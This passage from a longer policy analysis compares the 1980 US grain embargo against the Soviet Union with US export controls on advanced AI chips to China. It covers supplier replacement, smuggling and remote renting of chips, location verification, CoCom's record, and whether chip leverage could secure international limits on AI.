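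USDA's economists thought Congress would have raised the loan rate anyway to keep up with inflation. That is plausible, since American consumer prices rose by about half between 1977, when the rate became $2.35, and 1981, almost exactly the same proportion as the increase from $2.35 to $3.55. Bookins doubted that Congress would have gone so far in one step. The high rates lasted until 1985, when a new farm law cut them substantially. USDA had warned GAO that loan rates would be very hard to reduce after an emergency.

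### Reagan lifts the embargo

Carter's advisers had worried that the embargo would hurt him in the Iowa caucuses, but he beat Senator Edward Kennedy there by about two to one. The embargo became more of a liability later in the year, when American companies could sell foreign grain to the Soviet Union and Reagan came out in favour of ending it. Reagan carried Iowa and Kansas in November. The embargo probably contributed little to those wins, since Ford had carried both states in 1976, a year after his own halt to Soviet sales, and Carter lost 44 states in 1980.

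Carter's administration renewed the embargo two weeks before he left office. Reagan had opposed it as a candidate but took three months to end it. According to GAO's 1989 report, USDA wanted to resume normal trade, but the State Department objected because of the situation in Afghanistan. Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still fighting there. That July, USDA told GAO that the administration strongly opposed export controls that unfairly burdened any one part of the economy.

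When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan responded with sanctions on the Soviet Union that included a ban on negotiating a new long-term grain agreement. He did not stop grain sales, and he extended the existing agreement for another year. He lifted the ban on negotiations in April 1983.

### New suppliers

Lipovsky and colleagues give each country's share of Soviet wheat and coarse grain imports:

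| Marketing year | Total imports (million tons) | United States | Canada | Argentina | European Community | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–79 | 15.1 | 74% | 14% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1979–80 | 30.4 | 50% | 11% | 17% | 3% | 13% |
| 1980–81 | 34.0 | 24% | 20% | 33% | 4% | 9% |
| 1981–82 | 45.0 | 34% | 20% | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| 1982–83 | 32.0 | 19% | 28% | 30% | 12% | 3% |

In 1981–82, the first full year after the embargo, the United States sold the Soviet Union about 15 million tons of grain, more than before the embargo. The American share of Soviet grain imports was less than half its earlier level, because total imports had tripled and other countries supplied most of the increase. American sales then fell to 6.2 million tons in 1982–83. The figures for both years are preliminary.

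The United States had plenty of grain to sell. Its stocks of coarse grains more than doubled between 1978–79 and 1982–83. But by then the Soviet Union had signed long-term agreements with its other suppliers:

- Argentina: at least 4 million tons of coarse grains and 500,000 tons of soybeans a year from 1981 to 1985.
- Canada: at least 25 million tons of grain over five years, with C$1 billion of credit guaranteed by the Canadian government.
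- Brazil: 500,000 tons of soybeans and 400,000 tons of soybean meal a year from 1982 to 1986, and 500,000 tons of corn a year from 1983.

These agreements explain only part of the change. Argentina and Canada together sold the Soviet Union 18.5 million tons in 1982–83, twice the yearly minimum it had agreed to buy from them. In the agreement year that ended in September 1983, Soviet buyers took 6.1 million tons of American wheat and corn, almost exactly the required minimum. This suggests that they were avoiding American grain when they could, although the strong dollar and high loan rates also gave them a commercial reason to do so.

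### Making the next embargo harder

Congress responded to the embargo by protecting farmers and exporters from another one. The Agriculture and Food Act of 1981 requires the government to compensate farmers if the president, for national security or foreign policy reasons, restricts exports of a farm product to a country that bought more than 3 percent of American exports of that product in the previous year. The Secretary of Agriculture must pay farmers the difference between the market price over the next 60 days and parity, raise the loan rate to parity, or combine the two. Parity, a benchmark based on farmers' buying power in 1910–14, was well above the market price, and GAO wrote that the law made such an embargo "an expensive and cumbersome proposition".

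Under the law, however, farmers get no compensation if the president stops all American exports to the target country, including manufactured goods. Congress therefore made it costly to embargo food alone, as Carter had done, but did not add the same cost to a complete trade embargo.

Another law, which took effect in January 1983, established contract sanctity for farm goods. The president may not stop exports under a contract signed before an embargo if the contract calls for delivery within 270 days after the embargo begins. The only exceptions are a war declared by Congress or a national emergency declared by the president. Almost all the exporters who answered the Trade Commission's questionnaire praised the law, though some wanted protection without a time limit.

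If this law had existed in 1980, it would have blocked most of Carter's embargo. The contracts the CCC bought called for delivery between January and August, so the law would have protected them all. Without declaring an emergency, Carter could have withheld only the roughly 3 million tons that the Soviets were allowed to buy but had not yet ordered. The CCC would not have had to buy out the exporters, but the Soviet Union would have received most of its grain.

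Congress also limited the president's power under the general export control law that Carter had used. To break an existing contract for foreign policy reasons, the president must certify that a breach of the peace directly threatens American strategic interests, that stopping the goods will help remedy it, and that the controls will end when the threat does. A later farm law, the Food Security Act, declared a policy that the government should embargo farm goods only in a national emergency and should respect existing contracts even then.

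### The 1983 agreement and subsidised wheat

The second grain agreement, signed in August 1983, was partly meant to restore the United States' reputation as a supplier. In 1975 American officials had wanted to limit sudden Soviet purchases, but by 1983 the world had too much grain and they wanted to sell more. The Soviet Union promised to buy 9 million tons a year, up from 6 million, including at least 4 million each of wheat and corn. It could buy up to 12 million tons without consultation, up from 8 million. Soviet negotiators also got the clause that let the United States reduce supplies in a shortage removed, and won a vague promise of help with complaints about grain quality.

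The agreement did not settle the price. Both sides had accepted the words "the market price prevailing for these products", but American officials took them to mean the American price and Soviet officials the world price, and neither side could enforce its reading. This mattered when American wheat became more expensive than wheat from other exporters. The Soviet Union bought only 2.9 million tons of American wheat in the 1984–85 agreement year and about 150,000 tons the next year. Soviet officials argued that their country's large purchases of corn and soybeans made up for the shortfall, which American officials denied.

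In May 1985 the United States began to subsidise farm exports again under the Export Enhancement Program, which lowered the price of American wheat for many importers. At first the government excluded the Soviet Union for foreign policy reasons. On 1 August 1986 it offered Moscow subsidised wheat, but the subsidy was too small to match other sellers' prices. In April 1987 it offered 4 million tons with a larger subsidy, and Soviet buyers accepted.

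The Soviet Union bought almost 13 million tons of subsidised wheat in the two agreement years to September 1988, while its army was still in Afghanistan. The subsidies came to about $450 million, or about 95 cents a bushel, compared with about 37 cents a bushel on the wheat it bought in 1972 (neither figure is adjusted for inflation).

### Did the United States become an unreliable supplier?

Grain companies and farm groups told the Trade Commission that the embargoes of the 1970s, and especially that of 1980, had made customers doubt American supplies and had encouraged Canada, Argentina, Brazil and the European Community to grow and export more. The exporters who said this handled nearly 60 percent of American grain and soybean exports. They knew their customers well, but they also wanted Congress to outlaw embargoes, so their opinions need support from the trade figures.

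The figures for the first few years are mixed. The American share of world wheat and coarse grain exports fell from 58 percent in 1979–80 to 50 percent in 1982–83. Canadian farmers planted 60.6 million acres of grain and oilseeds in 1981, up from 56.2 million in 1980, and Argentine farmers also planted more. But the United States exported a record 114 million tons of grain in 1980–81, while the embargo was in force. The dollar rose 26 percent against other currencies between 1979 and 1982, while the Canadian dollar fell 12 percent.

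*U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, a University of Illinois study, covers a much longer period. farmdoc daily published it in 2018, after China had put tariffs on American soybeans in response to President Trump's tariffs. Its data show that American corn exports rose by 373 percent between 1970 and 1980 and wheat exports by 104 percent, but both soon stopped growing. Corn exports reached 61 million tons in the 1979 crop year and had not gone much higher by 2018. Wheat exports peaked at 48 million tons in 1981, and their highest level after that was 43 million in 1987, while wheat exports from the rest of the world kept rising.

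The study suggested that USDA's economists may have underestimated the embargo's damage in their 1986 analysis. They had blamed a strong dollar, slow growth and high loan rates. Since then the world economy had grown for decades, the dollar had fallen as well as risen, and the loan rates had come down after Congress cut them in 1985. American wheat and corn exports had still not lastingly passed their old peak. The study also suggested that four embargoes and moratoria in seven years had probably done more harm together than each would have done alone, though it noted that separating their effect from everything else was difficult, if not impossible.

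The timing of the decline does not fit the 1980 embargo very well. American wheat exports peaked a year after it began. The American share of world soybean exports was already falling after 1976, though the 1973 embargo may have contributed to that. The American share of corn exports fell by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2000. The faster decline after 2000, 2.2 points a year, is hard to blame on an embargo 20 years earlier.

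The buyers with the most reason to distrust the United States also came back when it had what they needed at a good price. Japan had kept buying American soybeans after the 1973 embargo. The American share of Soviet corn imports fell from 75 percent in the year to June 1979 to 42 percent in the year to June 1983, but was back up to 73 percent two years later, when the Soviet Union bought 14.9 million tons of American corn. The American share of Soviet wheat imports did not recover until 1988. Wheat was easier to buy elsewhere, and by 1988 Washington was paying part of the price.

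## Are advanced AI chips harder to replace than grain?

Advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, are much harder to replace than grain. Very few companies can make them, and a country that loses access needs years to develop its own, while Argentine farmers could plant for the Soviet market within a season. Even so, Chinese companies have probably replaced more than half of the computing power that American export controls have denied them since 2022. Most of the replacement was also American technology, which they smuggled in or rented abroad.

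### A few sellers in friendly countries

When the big grain exporters limited their sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, countries such as Thailand and Turkey sold it more. Advanced chips have no similar group of small suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, are the main makers of this memory.

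The machines that produce the chips come from even fewer places. Only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chipmaking tools, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

Washington therefore needs the help of four governments, all on good terms with it, whereas Carter needed Argentina's. It can also put legal pressure on foreign companies, because the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods they make with American technology. Carter relied on informal promises from other exporters.

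### What the United States banned and then allowed

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power Chinese customers bought legally, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022.

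| Period | Nvidia chips on legal sale | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they replaced but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the government banned them too. The H20 that followed had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it was good at running trained models.

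In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. By August it had allowed them again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. Under a January 2026 rule, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

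The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Soviet buyers had also avoided American grain in 1982–83, but other exporters had plenty then. China turned down American chips even though its own factories could not meet demand, because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors.

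On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of the sales, had left a week earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made computing

ChinaTalk added up the computing power available to Chinese companies by about the end of 2025.

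| Source of computing power | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The estimate of legal purchases is the firmest, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. The smuggling estimate comes from a simulation that draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity. Reports that Supermicro executives had plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The research institute Epoch AI put the total higher in *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

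Chips are easier to smuggle than grain because a few valuable ones fit in a shoebox. Some smugglers also move much larger shipments. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes a ring trading as "Luxuriate Your Life" that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers and sent them to China through Malaysia.

Renting computing capacity was simpler and apparently legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that selling such capacity was not an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. The data centres gave Chinese customers a way around the controls without breaking them, much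 as Spanish buyers did for Moscow in 1980 when they ordered American corn after Argentina sold its own to the Soviet Union.

Chinese companies seem more able to train large models on rented chips than ChinaTalk suggested. Its concern was that distance delays communication, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the centre's distance from the engineers matters much less.

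BIS (2026) announced a rule against this practice in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s and reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil also need a licence unless the user is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your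 Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

The president of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said the rule ["sets everyone back in China"]. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That forecast gives some idea of how much computing Chinese companies were expected to rent. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute.

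### The grain calculation, applied to chips

The method USDA used to measure the grain embargo also gives a rough estimate for chips. McGuire writes that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers have supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so at that share China would have bought 4 to 5 million.

| Million H100-equivalents, to about the end of 2025 | If China had bought 20% | If China had bought 25% |
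|---|---|---|
| Expected purchases without controls | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Legal purchases | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Supply cut | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Replaced by smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips | 2.4 (67%) | 2.4 (52%) |
| Shortfall | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The share of chips replaced is at least half, which is the share of the lost American grain that Soviet buyers replaced in the first year. ChinaTalk's ranges allow for anything from 30 to 100 percent, but either extreme is unlikely because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction.

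The calculation probably overstates both the cut and the replacement. American companies have been buying Nvidia's chips as fast as it can make them, so they might have outbid Chinese customers even without export controls. If China's share had fallen to 14 percent, China would have bought 2.8 million chips, and there would be no shortfall. Chinese companies would also have made some chips and rented some computing power without the controls, so not all of this was replacement. ChinaTalk rates Huawei's 910C chip at about 77 percent of an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60 percent as well.

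About 1.5 million of the 2.4 million replacement units were American chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented, whereas the Soviet Union replaced American grain with other countries' harvests. Better enforcement could therefore prevent much of the chip replacement. If the November rule had stopped all renting from the start, the share replaced would have been only 30 to 38 percent.

### Why new supply takes years

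Soviet buyers found more grain in the embargo's second year, but China's shortfall of AI chips is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. If China had bought 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's output, it would have received 4.6 to 5.8 million, and Huawei's production would replace 15 to 19 percent of that. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would raise the share replaced to between 21 and 26 percent. Even if Beijing let in all the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the share would reach only 31 to 39 percent, though smaller Chinese makers and rented chips would add more.

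Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. Feith, a defender of the controls, cites one from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that puts it at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. Epoch AI's own range goes up to 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

The replacement looks much more complete when measured by market share. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the research firm Bernstein projected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, while Huawei's reached about half. But Huawei could supply half of the chips sold in China while the country still had too few.

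Memory is the main obstacle. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, was adding capacity quickly, and SemiAnalysis expected in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it would stop being the bottleneck. But China makes little high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so some of the "Chinese-made" computing power in the earlier table came from chips with foreign parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026.

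As memory becomes less scarce, the quality of the processors will matter more. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC probably cannot print circuits finer than the 5-nanometre class this decade, and Epoch AI does not expect China to develop its own machines before 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography would overturn these forecasts.

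Chips are also less interchangeable than grain. Soviet farms could feed pigs wheat instead of corn at an extra cost of nearly a third. Huawei can link many weak chips to do the work of fewer strong ones, and one of its systems connects 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest chip provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though the two are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so its chips spend less time idle. Abbott and colleagues tested two models on the grain trade, and the one in which buyers change suppliers slowly fits chips better.

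### What the shortfall did to Chinese models

Chinese models have stayed closer to the American ones than the chip figures would suggest. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was trained on fewer and weaker chips but came close to a reasoning model released a few months earlier by the American company OpenAI. A member of a US congressional commission told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face, a site for models that anyone can download, were Chinese, though American companies do not release their best models there.

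James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the most advanced models need ever more computing power, while the amount needed to match any given model falls over time. A country short of chips can therefore follow the leaders without overtaking them. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

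Some of the Chinese progress may have come from banned chips. In November 2026 The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggested that the developers had trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If so, the small gap between the models is evidence of weak enforcement as well as clever engineering.

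### Can anyone tell where a chip is?

American officials could not track grain beyond a foreign port in 1980, and the Commerce Department has a similar problem with chips. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, quotes researchers who proposed a register of AI chips because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security does not know where exported chips are.

Unlike corn, a chip can be identified remotely. One way to verify its location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a coded message from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. A smuggler could keep the chip disconnected, but the lack of a response would show that something was wrong. Nvidia has reportedly built this capability, and members of Congress have proposed requiring it for exported chips. Sanders thinks it could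 reduce smuggling to negligible levels.

Location checks would not stop renting, because a chip in Malaysia would pass the check no matter who was using it. They also would not show what happens to chips sold legally to China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that it is almost impossible to verify who uses them once they arrive, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes the same criticism of the H200 licence conditions.

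For now, the government relies mostly on exporters. The November rule, like Carter's rules on transshipment, depends on what the exporter knows. It goes further, though, because BIS expects companies to keep records of who owns the data centre's customers and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports.

### What CoCom achieved

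The longest effort to deny technology to a rival was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude that CoCom probably slowed the Soviet military, but that its effect is hard to separate from that of the weak Soviet economy.

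The evidence they cite is mixed. The Pentagon official who ran the export controls estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it build quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

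Lind and Mastanduno write that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but used it badly, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying something new. Galeev and Sastry, who think CoCom broadly worked, describe the same waste. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee all tried to buy the same IBM computer.

Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to work less well than those on the Soviet bloc did, because Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and allies have more to lose. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They also found that lists of banned goods tend to grow. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington urged its allies to restrict even personal computers.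 They expect this growth to make controls harder to enforce and allies less willing to cooperate.

The November rule supports their prediction that the controls would grow, since it extended them to rented computing power and five more countries. Their evidence of Chinese self-reliance has held up less well. They cite Huawei's chips as a sign of adaptation, but the company's best chip of 2025 depended on TSMC and South Korean memory.

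### Do controls create rivals?

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the agreement that replaced CoCom, argues that export controls usually fail and strengthen foreign competitors. Writing for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, he lists goods that the United States restricted and others then learned to make. When the United States blocked exports of satellite parts, European governments subsidised their own manufacturers. When it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed the Bayraktar. In the 1990s it limited sales of powerful processors to China, but buyers could combine several weaker ones. He thinks these limits encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

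These are reasonable warnings, but other countries could develop most of those goods within a few years, without depending on a machine that only one company makes. Lewis partly accepts the distinction. In an earlier CSIS article, *The End of Export Controls*, he wrote that blocking sales of chipmaking equipment had set China back years, while blocking chip sales had only accelerated its efforts. He wanted to sell China the chips but not the equipment.

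Defenders of the controls answer that both matter. Sanders says that even with the present smuggling, the controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI. McGuire calculated that if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. He also estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that the purpose was to gain time, since China would not have stayed dependent on Western chips anyway.

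The H200 case supports Rasser on that last point. The United States offered China a much better chip than Huawei could make, but Beijing still held most of the chips at the border to protect its own industry. The Institute for Progress had argued that American sales would add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese production, because Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic chips. Lewis could reply that China learned from the earlier bans not to depend on American suppliers, much as the Soviet Union signed long-term grain contracts with Argentina, Canada and Brazil after 1980. But those countries could supply the grain from their next harvest, while Huawei is still waiting for the memory it needs to make its chips.

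## Could trade pressure secure restraint on AI where the grain embargo failed?

Trade pressure could probably help secure some limits on AI, but a chip embargo alone would probably fail as the grain embargo did. China needs American AI chips more than the Soviet Union needed American corn, so Washington has more leverage than Carter had. But Washington would also be demanding more, because Chinese leaders would have to hold back a technology that they think their country's security depends on. A deal in which China gets chips under inspection and both countries accept limits has better prospects. The Trump administration has eased its chip controls more than once since 2025, but in return for money, minerals and farm purchases rather than limits on AI.

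### What would China have to do?

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, describes the strictest version of restraint. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and restrict research that weakened this limit. They would track chip production so that only monitored data centres received new chips, and would let other states check all of this. If someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor what people ran on their chips, even in small clusters.

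The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss much milder steps. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. They had already agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

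The table lists possible demands, from the easiest to the hardest. The last column is an inference, not part of any proposal.

| Demand | What China would have to do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Compare how each country tests models before release | Very little |
| Incident reports | Tell Washington about serious AI incidents | Some secrecy |
| Human control of military AI | Keep people involved in decisions on major operations | Some speed in war |
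| Safeguards on chips | Let outsiders confirm where chips are, who uses them and for what | Privacy for its companies and army |
| A cap on training | Stop training runs above a set amount of computing power | Its best chance of overtaking the United States |

In most proposals, the United States and its allies put pressure on China, because they control the supply of advanced chips. A wider coalition could press any country that stayed out of an agreement. China could also press the United States, since it dominates the supply of several minerals, but it has used that power to fight tariffs and chip controls, not to slow American AI.

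### Denial, punishment and access

A government can restrict trade to deny a rival the means of building advanced AI or to punish it for something it has done. It can also offer access to the goods as a reward for signing an agreement. People often confuse these uses, although a policy that suits one may undermine another.

American chip policy since October 2022 has mostly aimed to deny China advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats export controls as the backbone of an effort to stop such chips from spreading, much as governments control the ingredients of chemical weapons. It also proposes chips that report their location and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, defends the controls as a way to keep democracies ahead of China. In September 2026 its chief executive,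 Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide, but also for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Denial works if China has fewer chips, however it uses them, so a Chinese promise to slow down would not be a reason to end it.

Punishment appears mainly in proposals for AI treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members respond first with diplomacy and economic sanctions if they find anyone working on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests trade restrictions on those who exceed limits on computing power or evade the tracking of chips. Both proposals tie sanctions to a rule that governments would know in advance.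 Carter, however, imposed the grain embargo to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, and nobody had told Soviet leaders beforehand that invading would lead to one.

The usual model for an offer of access is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, which would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced chips. A review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes a plan by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether states met common standards, with trade as the incentive to qualify. The plan drew on a finding that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement.

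Some writers would use pressure to secure an agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire proposes tightening chip controls now to widen the American lead, then negotiating limits once China has more to fear from American AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

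The Trump administration has offered China access to American technology, but not in exchange for limits on AI. In August 2025 it let the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into something like a bargaining chip, and Bessent asked of the arrangement, "why not expand it?" In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno said that Washington later offered to loosen its controls on software and AI if China sold it critical minerals and bought more American soybeans.

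### Would the other sellers join?

Other exporters offset much of the grain embargo by selling more to the Soviet Union. Advanced chips come from a few countries friendly to Washington, so their governments could make a chip embargo work if they agreed on its purpose.

An earlier embargo on China suggests that such agreement may not last. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes how the United States and its allies restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union from 1952, during the Korean War. Washington made American aid conditional on compliance and put heavy pressure on Japan, which relied on Chinese raw materials. Allied support weakened after the 1953 armistice, and the extra restrictions ended in 1957. The United States kept its own embargo until 1971, while British trade with China grew from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970.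 Gray concludes that allies accepted the cost while the threat felt immediate and resumed trade when it receded.

The chip controls also lack a body like CoCom, whose members met weekly. Mastanduno says Washington now makes separate deals with each supplier. The allies were angry about the offer on minerals and soybeans because Washington had just told them to restrict their own sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan cannot plan around a policy that changes so often. Trump scrapped Biden's worldwide rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed sales of the H200, while Congress was working on tighter controls.

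If Washington offered to relax controls in return for limits on AI, allies could raise the same objection. But they might find that offer easier to accept, because limits on AI would protect them too, while Chinese purchases of American soybeans do not. This is an inference, since no ally has yet had to respond to such an offer.

### Could China accept the demand?

Carter never told the Soviet Union what it would have to do for him to lift the embargo. A demand about AI could be much clearer. Small demands hardly need trade pressure. The Chinese government had wanted a dialogue on AI for years, according to McGuire, and it agreed to the incident channel while the United States was easing some chip controls.

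A cap on training is a much larger demand. McGuire, who handled AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, thinks the Chinese government would treat it as arms control, which it distrusts. Chinese military strategists have argued that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in arms talks with the United States. China also has no memory of a shared near-disaster like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on nuclear risks within nine months of that crisis. McGuire expects China to refuse serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up.

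A demand for restraint is even harder to accept when it comes with export limits. Amodei's essay called for both worldwide pacing of AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and treated the call for pacing as cover for the chip limits.

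McGuire proposes making the American lead in AI so large that China gives up hope of closing it. He puts the lead at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. China would then have reason to accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on American AI. He points out that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that the loopholes in the controls are policy choices Washington could reverse.

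One reason to doubt this plan is that Chinese developers have stayed close to the American ones despite a large shortage of chips, partly by smuggling and renting chips and partly through better methods. Chatham House argues that more efficient algorithms will keep weakening any control that relies on hardware alone. McGuire could reply that nobody has tried strict enforcement, and the November rule on rented chips is too recent to test his claim. The other reason is an inference from his own argument. An American government two years ahead and still gaining would have less reason to limit itself, so the deal might become less likely just as China became more willing.

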